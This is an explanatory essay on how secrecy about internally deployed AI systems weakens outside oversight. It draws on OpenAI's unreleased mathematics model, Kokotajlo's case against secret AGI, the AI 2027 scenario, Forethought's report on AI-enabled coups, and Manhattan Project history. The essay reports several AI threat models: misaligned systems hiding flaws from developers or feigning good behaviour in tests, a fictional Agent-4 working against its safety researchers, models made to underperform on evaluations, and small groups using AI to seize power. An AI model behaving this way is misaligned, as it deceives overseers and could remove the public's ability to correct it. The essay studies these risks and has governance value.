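# How secrecy at AI companies can weaken outside oversight of decisions made by small groups

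## What AI companies know that outsiders do not

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the world's most capable AI systems. Their staff use each new system before customers do, sometimes for months, and during that time management decides how much to tell anyone else. This period worries AI governance researchers for two reasons. First, a system that no outsider can examine may be unsafe in ways its makers have missed or played down. Second, a few executives, perhaps with a few government officials, may make major, hard-to-reverse decisions about the system while people who might object do not know there is anything to decide.

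How much secrecy weakens outside oversight depends on when outsiders learn of a system, what stays hidden from them, and which facts a regulator or court would need to act.

### From training to release

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them until the model performs well. Developers save and test copies, called checkpoints, along the way, so a company can have a working model before training ends. If the tests go well, employees start using the model for real work, such as writing code, running experiments or generating training data for its successor. The company releases the model to customers later, if at all.

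Outsiders usually get the details when a model is released, in a system card, the developer's report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI published an update on its preparations but left further safety results for the system card, which came out on release day. Companies decide what, if anything, to disclose earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for instance, describes an internal model that the company withdrew from staff use after it misbehaved, then restored several weeks before the post appeared.

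Internal deployment is the use of an AI system for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can also use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) use a narrower definition, which covers only systems that the developer reserves for itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses a definition broader than theirs, which also covers released models if the company uses them for "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes its own AI research, development or infrastructure.

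The wider definition seems better for thinking about oversight, because a company can use a released model differently in-house. Kwon and Casper point out that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that they may let a system change code or launch training runs. A customer who knows the public version well may know little about the internal one.

Stix and colleagues also explain why the gap might widen. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, so a system that can do part of their work helps the leading company pull further ahead. The company then has less reason to share that system with customers, some of whom are rivals. Stix and colleagues think companies will probably keep a growing number of systems, especially the most advanced, for internal use only, possibly for as long as those systems are in use. Companies have continued to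 release strong models since that forecast.

### What stays secret, and why

An AI company's model weights and the code around them are valuable in themselves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and gains both the benefit of the company's investment and any dangerous abilities the model has. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and the company's precautions included stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints. There is little to say against this kind of secrecy, because an overseer can question a company closely without having a copy of its model.

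Disclosing what a system can do carries real risks, though some details are riskier than others. Charnock and colleagues mention that a rival could learn of a new training run well before release, or notice that a company had shifted computing power towards internal research and feel pushed to do the same. A detailed description of safeguards can help people evade them. It can also help misaligned systems, which pursue goals or follow rules other than the ones their developers intended. But overseers cannot do their job without knowing at least roughly what a system can do. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give the public high-level summaries, in some cases after a short delay, and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties under confidentiality agreements. If that works, it would remove much of the apparent conflict between security and oversight, because companies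 could keep information from competitors while still sharing it with overseers.

Companies also know what their leaders decided and why, including who may use the model, how long it works unsupervised, and which staff warnings they set aside. Some of this touches trade secrets, because it reveals where in the training process a company relies on its own models, and people deliberate more frankly in private. Companies also want to protect their reputations, since reporting a high degree of autonomy or thin human review invites scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues concede that their remedies cannot fully remove this worry, though one might reply that they shouldn't, because the disclosure is meant to invite scrutiny. If an account of a decision leaves out technical detail, a company has little reason to hide it from a regulator for fear of theft, but still has ample reason to hide it for fear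 of embarrassment.

### Who oversees, and what each overseer needs

External oversight is scrutiny by people who do not answer to the company's management and who have some way to question, correct or stop the company's decisions. A board of directors is a borderline case because it belongs to the company, but management answers to it. The information an overseer needs depends on what the overseer can do.

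| Overseer | What it can do | What it needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Replace the chief executive, delay a release, halt internal use | Which systems staff are using, how they performed in tests, which warnings management rejected |
| Regulators | Demand documents, inspect, impose penalties | That the law covers the company, that the system exists, roughly what it can do and how staff use it |
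| Legislatures | Pass laws, hold hearings | How fast capabilities are moving and where current law falls short |
| Courts | Order disclosure, award damages, forbid conduct | A specific harm or breach, with facts that tie it to the company |
| Independent researchers | Find flaws, reproduce or refute claims | Access to the model, or at least to its prompts, outputs and test methods |
| Press | Publicise, and so prompt the others to act | A document, an inside source or a visible failure |

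When a company knows these things and an overseer cannot find them out independently, the company has an advantage that economists call information asymmetry. Some asymmetry exists for every product, but Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment makes it much greater, by comparing what reaches a regulator about released products and about internally deployed systems.

When a company sells access to a system, outsiders learn that the system exists. Users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors measure their own products against it, whether or not the developer cooperates. Kwon and Casper find that when only employees use the system, all these signals disappear, and outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. This also removes a form of correction, because companies often fix problems once they become public.

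Outsiders do get some signals, because employees talk. In November 2026 the news site Axios interviewed more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays what staff said, which was that the models surpass anything released in mathematics, science and AI research, that they have become harder to control in internal tests, and that some may never reach the public. These accounts are valuable, but they depend on people being willing to talk, and readers have no way to test them.

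Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators seeking information about a company's internal AI systems. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority, then compels disclosure, checks compliance and enforces the rules. To establish authority over an internal system, it must know such things as how much computing power went into training, what the system can do and how the company uses it, but it can't demand those facts until it has established that authority. With a register of developers, which New York's law requires, the regulator knows which companies to ask but still not which systems to ask about.

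Courts face a similar problem, since a plaintiff usually has to allege specific facts before a judge will order a company to open its files. But this circularity comes from how legislators have written the rules, and in nuclear power and drug development, companies must disclose information before a product reaches anyone. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols before and during testing.

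### OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model

The internal-external gap is the difference, in time or in capability, between a company's best internal system and what outsiders can use or know about. The gap is normally hard to observe, but in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI made part of it visible by publishing the work of a model it had not released.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. A mathematical institute had offered a million dollars for a solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the chronology. Training began on 28 August and was still under way at the time of the announcement. On 1 September staff set large groups of agents, all running on the new model, to work on famous open problems, and on 5 September one group of about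 10,000 agents reached an answer. OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. It did not publish the model, which it described as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its best public system, and it gave no benchmark scores to show how much more capable the model was.

Outsiders learned that OpenAI's mathematics model existed eleven days after its training started. OpenAI made this quick disclosure voluntarily, saying that the world should know about the pace of progress, but it did not release the model. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts, which Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* counts as 372 families of results. The accompanying announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says that OpenAI is working to "responsibly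 release" the model and gives no date. On 17 November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which Exame describes as distinct from the unreleased systems that staff had been discussing. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the mathematics model as not public on 29 November. The gap in access had lasted three months by 1 December, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still describing the company's "next class of models" as forthcoming.

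Definitions of internal deployment fit this case awkwardly. The model meets the test that Stix and colleagues set, because only OpenAI could use it. But the list of privileged tasks from Charnock and colleagues does not include proving theorems about fluids, and the September announcement describes no other work for the model. OpenAI itself referred to an effort to "evaluate" the model. A rule that depended on any one of these terms could miss the case.

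Outsiders could check the mathematics to some extent. Lean let them test the logic without access to the model, but according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written Navier–Stokes paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results in the October manuscripts had a Lean version, and that OpenAI withdrew three papers after experts found a significant error.

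Claims about the model itself are much harder to check. OpenAI told reporters that a single agent had produced nearly every October paper from a single prompt, but it withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem, against the recommendations of its outside advisory group. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating the single-agent claim as unverified until people can use the model and replicate the results. He also wants to see which of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI tried the model failed to solve. A list of those failures would reveal more about the model's limits than another hundred successes.

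One dispute is over whether OpenAI trained a model on a mathematician's unpublished work, which only the company could know. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems, had put his drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. In a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), he says he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. In its announcement, OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw his work or looked up specific user data. It also says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from his use of its products helped to improve its models, and Buckmaster has no way to find out more.

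A later result shows how much releasing a document can help outsiders assess a claim. On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, rests on sound foundations. It credited an internal model, possibly a different one, and gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and released the Lean code, but two days later Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the written proof was still unreleased. Within a day of the code's release, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, objected that the official problem statement expressly excludes the kind of existence proof that OpenAI had produced. Whoever is right, nobody could have made that objection precisely in October, before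 the code was public.

Anthropic is in a similar position. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it using what Exame calls a research version of Anthropic's model Claude. The gap between internal and public models may extend beyond mathematics. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card in which OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first "externally released" model to reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an internal model had reached the threshold earlier.

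Companies may have good reasons to hold such models back. Early release could do harm if the models are as hard to control as the employees told Axios, and OpenAI said that its safety requirements might delay launches. But the same people who know how capable the model is also decide how fast to develop it. When OpenAI set up its mathematics advisory group on 21 September, after criticism from 25 Fields Medal winners, it asked the group to help with reviewing and sharing results. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that the group would not advise on how fast OpenAI should proceed internally.

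## The argument that secret AI development concentrates power

OpenAI kept its mathematics model in-house and decided internally how fast to develop it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, expects companies to do the same with far more powerful systems and to keep those systems secret. He argued this in the organisation's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at all cognitive work. He thought there was a good chance someone would train one before 2030.

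### Who would know about AGI

Kokotajlo predicts that leaders who had AGI would try to keep it secret for longer than companies do now, while using it to automate their own research and build stronger systems. He expects them to fear a public backlash, and to fear that competitors would race harder if they heard the news. Privately, they might also worry that a government would slow them down or close the project.

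He guessed in 2025 that the public typically heard of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He gives no data for this, although Stix and colleagues mention that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, which fits his estimate. OpenAI's quick announcement of its mathematics model doesn't fit.

Companies often fail to keep secrets. Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, both became public in 2018 and set off staff protests. Kokotajlo thinks an AGI project could be easier to keep secret, because companies will probably tighten security and separate their teams so that most employees don't know what the best system can do. AGI would also do much of the research itself, so the project would need fewer people. Only senior leaders, security staff and a few teams would know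 what the system can do.

That leaves a few dozen people to make the system trustworthy and to work out whether they have succeeded. Their reports would go to a similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials from the US executive branch, who would decide which worries to take seriously and which remedies cost too much. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement with the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, whose leaders worked to hide it from Congress.

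### Why leaders would tell the President

Kokotajlo argues that company leaders would bring in the White House even if they meant to seize power for themselves. If the President knew nothing about the project, an employee could tell him and he might shut it down. But he would see the same employee as a traitor if the leaders had already briefed him and asked for his help in keeping the technology away from China.

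If the President were informed, his staff could also improve the project's security and help discredit anyone who leaked. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could shut the project down without the President's approval. But the President could not assess the technical evidence himself, and he would hesitate to consult many outside experts because each one might leak.

The reasoning applies equally to well-meaning leaders, who would brief the President to get protection from spies. Either way, the White House could stop the project but would get most of its information from the people running it. Kokotajlo probably underrates Congress and the courts, because Congress can summon witnesses and pass laws, and a judge can order a company to stop. But they would first have to learn about the project. Congress also has less power over a company that funds itself than it had over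 a wartime programme that needed public money.

### What the small group would decide

The group would face pivotal decisions about an advanced AI system, meaning choices whose effects are large and hard to reverse. Many of Kokotajlo's examples concern who may use the system and for what. The military would want help with the next war, the company's lawyers with lawsuits, and the security team with identifying employees who might be leaking. Everyone with access would already be asking for advice on everything from office politics to national politics. Someone would have to decide which of these uses to allow and whether to record them.

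The group would also choose the system's goals and limits. It would decide whether the system should always tell the truth, and whether it should follow its official instructions in every case or refuse and alert the public if its controllers become corrupt. It would also decide whether the system should obey the company or the government if the two come into conflict, which would largely determine who is in charge.

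The people in charge would also have to weigh evidence of danger. A system that behaves well in tests might be pretending. Researchers might propose a redesign that would let people monitor its reasoning, but the redesign would take time and money, would produce a weaker system and might not work. The system's own research might also reach a conclusion that embarrasses the people in charge. They could retrain it until it stopped producing that conclusion, and nobody else would know about the original result.

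Outside experts could help with the questions about evidence, because more people examining a model may find a flaw that a small team has missed. Whom the system should obey is a political question that expertise doesn't settle, and secrecy prevents everyone outside the group from having a say in it.

### Two bad outcomes

Kokotajlo thinks the company will most likely end up with a misaligned system that is more capable than people at almost everything and that the small group believes to be safe. Developers can notice and fix most alignment failures, but some would lead a system to hide the problem from them. If that system is more capable than its developers and has wide permissions inside the company, a single such failure could be catastrophic, and he expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few. He points out that SpaceX's test launches ended in explosions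 even though its engineers could simulate a rocket using well-understood physics. AI developers have no comparable theory of how training shapes a system's goals. The people in charge would also have a motive to believe that they had not taken huge risks.

Kokotajlo may be wrong about this, and the system may do what its controllers want. In that case a tiny group would hold unprecedented power. Its members could use the system to take over the government, and even if they never tried, they would face smaller temptations. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who worry that they will be tried for earlier reckless decisions once they share power, so they ask the AI how to avoid a trial. This danger seems more believable to me than a takeover, because it requires only that people protect themselves.

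Training a system to refuse this kind of request would help, but the same leaders choose the rules and could change them. If the system is secret, nobody outside the company would notice the change.

### The deciding group in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and several colleagues put the argument into a story, *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its increasingly capable AI systems month by month. The introduction describes the scenario as an attempt to predict accurately, not a recommendation.

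By May 2027 in the scenario, the President and his advisers have been briefed and shown an early version of Agent-3, OpenBrain's latest system. Few others have access to the newest capabilities, and most officials, academics and journalists underestimate the pace of progress. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external releases as deployment, so the British government learns nothing. New security rules also push some people out of the company, including employees sympathetic to AI safety, who managers fear might blow the whistle.

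By September, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them and ask to suspend it, but the evidence is circumstantial and management hesitates. In October someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time.

Congress issues subpoenas and allied governments protest. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees, who jointly manage the project. The safety researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other staff answer that the case is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead.

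The scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, development continues and an AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, outside researchers join the project, which switches to a design that people can monitor more easily. The summary of *AI 2027* says that the resulting superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, is aligned to senior company and government officials, "giving them power over the fate of humanity".

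The story can't confirm its own assumptions, but it shows more clearly than the essay that exposure may not change who makes the decision. The whistleblower's account reaches the front page and Congress is furious, yet a handful of company and government leaders still choose what to do with Agent-4. Even in the better ending, everyone else has to hope that those leaders use their power well.

### Exclusive access and the risk of a coup

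In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the same danger without assuming that the AI is misaligned. They consider how a small group could use advanced AI to take control of a state, including an established democracy. One of the three risk factors they describe is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI capabilities that others lack and may not know exist.

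The argument is that access to the best AI systems is likely to narrow in two ways. The number of leading projects may shrink as training costs rise, or because a government merges them. Within each project, fewer people may have access to the best system. Today a company's researchers need strong models to do their work. Once AI can do that work, leaders could replace the researchers and keep the system for themselves. Executives might demand unmonitored access on grounds of productivity while safety rules restrict everyone else, and heads of state could ask for the same access on grounds of national security.

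People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and ordinary workers, who can refuse an order, delay it or warn someone. A leader with sole control of a sufficiently capable AI workforce could do without much of this cooperation, leaving fewer people to persuade and fewer who might reveal the plan.

Secrecy also leaves potential opponents unprepared. Forethought argues that if many groups had comparable AI, they could keep one another in check. A legislature that doesn't know about a capability has no reason to demand access to it or restrict its use. Auditors may be working with much weaker systems than the one they are examining. Leaders might also instruct a model to underperform in tests so that outsiders underestimate it. When Forethought's report came out in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose publicly what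 their internal models could do.

The authors acknowledge that all this depends on AI well beyond what existed in 2025. They also suspect that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to be able to. If so, sharing access early could prevent many attempts, because the opportunity would never arise.

### Power that nobody notices

Stix and colleagues explain why outsiders might miss such a concentration of power. Until now, a big advance in AI has usually required a lot of new hardware, and people can see data centres and chip orders. If a company's AI improves itself mainly through better software, there may be no new data centres or chip orders to see.

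They use a simple calculation to illustrate how fast this could go. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a year later a developer needs a third of the computing power for the same result. They imagine an internal AI that raises the yearly improvement to ninefold. Since $9^{1/2} = 3$, the company would make a year's normal progress in six months.

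Faster progress would widen the gap between a company's algorithms and the ones outsiders know about, even if the time lag stayed the same. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a company six months ahead of what outsiders know has algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient. If efficiency grows ninefold each year, the same six-month lead makes them three times as efficient.

In the main example given by Stix and colleagues, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system. They may begin with legitimate work and drift into using the system for their own ends. Corporate abuse normally requires intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, but here the AI could do most of the work. Stix and colleagues also describe how a company's leaders could gain power without anyone planning it. A government comes to rely on the company's AI for important work,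 which gives those leaders unelected influence over public decisions. Regulators and trade unions might restrain them, but regulators move slowly and a union has little leverage over a company with few human workers.

The claim about invisible progress is only partly convincing. A company that pulled far ahead would presumably want to use its advantage, and customers or competitors might notice the effects. But they might notice late and might not know the cause.

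### Whether the secret could last

The weakest step in Kokotajlo's argument is probably the prediction that companies could hide AGI's existence. Employees talk, as the November interviews with Axios showed. OpenAI's leaders also chose to announce the mathematics model, since a company that needs investors and recruits has reasons to publicize its progress as well as hide it. Kokotajlo concedes that some forms of training, such as learning from millions of conversations with customers, would be hard to conceal.

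But he is talking about months, and the group could make many of its pivotal decisions in that time, so the secret need not last long. A leak may also be too vague to help. Outsiders who read the November interviews learned that powerful models existed, but not who was using them or which safety warnings the company had rejected. If the argument is about those details, it doesn't depend on AGI's existence staying secret.

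### Whether rivals would keep pace

A company can't dominate for long if others are close behind. *AI 2027* assumes a single American leader, but that has not happened so far. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and it describes a new scenario in which two competitors are only a month behind. The autumn's mathematics results also suggest a close race, since Anthropic claimed a major proof from an unreleased model of its own about ten weeks after OpenAI did.

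Forethought agrees that a single project would be much more dangerous, but sees a serious risk even with several. Competition between companies does little to help a legislature or a public that has no access to their best systems. Executives at two companies might watch each other closely while both tell outsiders very little.

The protection a close rival provides also depends on how fast AI is improving. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a one-month lead amounts to an advantage of about 10% in efficiency. At the pace *AI 2027* imagines for September 2027, a year's progress every week, a one-month lead amounts to more than four years of ordinary progress.

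### Whether openness would make the race worse

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness. He thought that news of AGI would set off an intense race, and that whoever cut corners on safety or used the technology most aggressively would win. He believed the best hope was for responsible people to build AGI first and keep it secret.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons for changing his mind. He now thinks competitors are already racing about as hard as they can, so an announcement would not speed them up much. He expects the Chinese government to find out through spying anyway, just as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress did not. He also says he was wrong to assume that the only alternative to secrecy was to publish the model for anyone to copy. He no longer trusts the plan of letting good people win, because he thinks even they would be tempted to abuse so much power.

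The comparison with Soviet espionage addresses only part of the concern about disclosure. American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviets spied on the bomb programme, so they might learn something new from disclosure. Publishing a high score can show competitors which line of research is working and help them raise money for the same work. Wide access to a model is also risky because competitors can train their own systems on its answers.

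Kokotajlo's position is stronger for test scores and safety arguments than for code or training methods, which reveal much more. People in the industry may already have a fair idea of what their competitors can do, but legislators and the public do not, so they would learn the most from publication. The effect on safety also depends on how companies would use a comfortable lead. Narrowing that lead would do real harm if they would use it to work on safety, but little harm if they would use it to build the next system sooner. Nobody has shown which they would do.

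He also sees openness as part of a different strategy, in which countries agree to slow down together. An essay that Axios' *First look* (2026) covered in July proposes a related agreement among the major powers, with the United States and China accepting a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over many years. Governments could hardly verify a slowdown if companies hid what their best systems could do. Such an agreement would be difficult to reach, and without one Kokotajlo's case depends more on his belief that the race cannot get much worse.

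### Whether AI research gives a fast-growing lead

Many of the worst scenarios assume that a company's AI will speed up AI research, which will produce better AI, and so on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this loop would keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ for the rate at which it improves, and $C$ for the capabilities of AI systems. An elasticity, written $\varepsilon$, is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. In their baseline model, progress accelerates by itself if

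$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. The product $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures the effect of the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If the term and the product add up to less than 1, growth gradually slows without more people or computing power. So AI could do all of a company's research and progress might still fail to take off, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

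To apply this to real systems, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research organisation Epoch AI. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself only if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. On these figures the loop was not yet sustaining itself in September 2026, but they think the effect has been growing and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

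The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it could easily be off by several points. The condition can also stop holding, for example if a company runs short of computing power for experiments. And AI might become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other work, which would weaken the link between a research lead and political power.

A company could gain a good deal from a hidden model even if progress stays well short of an explosion. If the 9% gains compound, a company whose internal model scores five points above its rivals' best would get about 54% more research out of the same people and computers, since $1.09^5 \approx 1.54$. This calculation is my own illustration, and it ignores the bottlenecks.

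Newer evidence doesn't settle the matter. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for self-improvement, but that rating covers what the model can do, not how much faster OpenAI's research now goes. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they most need, including how fast algorithms improve inside the companies and what share of technical advances AI produces. Only the companies have these figures, so outsiders might not notice if the loop of AI improving AI began to sustain itself.

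### What the authors would make public

Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, and scientists to be able to study them, without letting terrorists obtain the weights. He would begin by asking chief executives to promise publicly that they will not develop AGI in secret. Companies and governments would then adopt reporting rules, so that no company could keep its progress secret without breaking a commitment. For example, once a system reached an agreed score on certain tests, its developer would publish its internal systems' best results on all the important measures of capability.

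Kokotajlo would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers access to every model that a company still uses internally. They would query these models through the company's servers, under heavy monitoring, to look for dangerous behaviour or work on alignment. Each company would publish, and keep up to date, a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The public could comment on it, and employees could criticise it online without asking for approval. Kokotajlo says he is less confident in these particular policies than in the argument behind them.

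Other authors would share less with the public. Stix and colleagues recommend giving details of internal systems to cleared staff and relevant government agencies. This protects sensitive information but may add little independent scrutiny if the agencies all answer to a President who is part of the small group. Forethought would have companies publish what they safely can and send the rest to several groups, including employees, independent auditors and legislators from every major party. The auditors would need enough access to check that a company's account is accurate and its redactions are justified.

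These measures would let bad actors learn about some capabilities sooner, and a few of the 10,000 researchers might misuse the model or copy its answers for a competitor. Monitoring would catch some of this, though it is hard to tell a safety researcher testing for dangerous behaviour from someone who wants the dangerous answer. Companies would also have to keep explaining systems that change every few weeks. Kokotajlo accepts these drawbacks because he expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into checking the safety cases and studying the models, and because a group that others are watching would find it harder to gain power unnoticed.

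His proposals would still leave the decisions with the same few people, as he admits, so they would work only if those people cared what informed critics thought. Forethought proposes spreading the authority as well, for instance through stronger boards and contracts that let either a company or the government veto especially dangerous projects. That would slow some decisions, including urgent ones.

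## The Manhattan Project: who knew and who decided

Kokotajlo claims in his AI Futures Project essay that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This is nearly right, but in 1944 seven congressional leaders learned what the project's money was for and agreed to help hide it from their colleagues. They had no part in deciding how the military would use the bomb.

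### The people in charge

President Franklin Roosevelt left broad policy to a group of five. *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson*, issued after Hiroshima, lists them as Stimson, Vice President Henry Wallace, Army chief of staff George Marshall, and two scientists who managed wartime research, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The Army took over the work in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. That December, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants, a commitment that eventually cost more than $2 billion.

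Groves divided the work so that most people knew only their own part. He also controlled the officers who enforced the secrecy. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how officers in each regional command bypassed their own generals and reported on the project to Major John Lansdale, who reported to Groves. When an Army reorganisation threatened this arrangement at the end of 1943, Groves moved Lansdale's unit into his own organisation.

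Groves could set security advice aside when it got in his way. In June 1943 an Army investigator reported that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves ordered his clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

### How Congress paid for it

At first the War Department used money it already had. By the fiscal year that began in July 1944 it needed new funds, and it hid the requests inside other items in the military budget. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, quotes Groves's later account. Until July 1945 most of the money came from two budget headings, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production". Congress authorised this spending by voting for both, but most members did not know what it was for.

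In February 1944 Stimson, Marshall and Bush briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin. Stimson went through the costs and the construction schedule, Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into the war plans, and Bush described the science and the likely power of the weapon. Groves recalled that the three congressmen approved "without reservation". They agreed that the War Department would tell Rayburn where in the bill it had put the money, he would tell the other two, and together they would ask a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items.

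Four senators heard about the project in June: Alben Barkley and Wallace White, who led the two parties, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior members of the subcommittee on military spending.

Pry calls it a myth that Congress played no role and argues that the project could not have succeeded without these seven members. They did make it possible, and three were Republicans, so the group was not limited to the President's party. But they made up just over 1% of Congress, and Roosevelt had approved the plants fourteen months before the first briefing. They heard the case only from officials who wanted the money, and because they had promised secrecy, they could not ask an independent physicist whether it was sound.

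Senator Thomas expected complaints. According to an archive's summary of his letter to Groves, *The Legislative History of the Atomic Bomb Development*, he wanted a statement to help explain how the government had spent so much without Congress knowing. The archive dates the letter to 10 June 1944, but the contents suggest that he wrote it after the war.

### Legislators who asked questions

By February 1945 the project employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion, and members of Congress were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, was responsible for securing the project's funding. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), he told Stimson that the members were growing restless because they could learn nothing officially. Two weeks earlier he had asked a House subcommittee, in closed session, to let him transfer more funds into "Expediting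 Production". He told the subcommittee that the project was extremely secret, vital to winning the war, and under way at the President's direction. He declined to answer several other questions, and nobody on the subcommittee objected.

Albert Engel, a Republican on another House subcommittee, did object. A year earlier, he had dropped plans for an inspection at Patterson's request. Now he said he had a duty to find out what the War Department was spending public money on, and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson rebuked him for dictating a letter about the project to a stenographer. He also told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself. Whether or not that was true, he did not tell them what the money was buying.

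Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested letting four discreet legislators tour the main sites. In May five House members, including Engel, visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

Senator Harry Truman had more power to investigate than Engel, because he chaired a committee that looked for waste and fraud in war production. When the committee wanted to visit the plutonium works near Pasco, Washington, the War Department refused. Stimson persuaded Truman to leave the matter until after the war. Bush later gave a similar explanation for Congress's cooperation, saying that members trusted their leaders, who trusted Stimson.

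Truman had picked up hints about a new weapon, but nobody properly briefed him when he became Vice President in January 1945, even though his predecessor, Wallace, had belonged to the policy group. Stimson mentioned the project to him on 12 April, the day Roosevelt died, and explained it in full with Groves on 25 April. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), written two days before that meeting, estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. As President, Truman alone could overrule everyone else in the project, and he had about fifteen weeks to learn about it before Hiroshima.

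### What the Soviet Union knew

Soviet intelligence had much better access. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. American officers had suspected Soviet espionage at the Berkeley laboratory as early as 1943. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and Pry notes that Washington had not known about the crash programme behind it.

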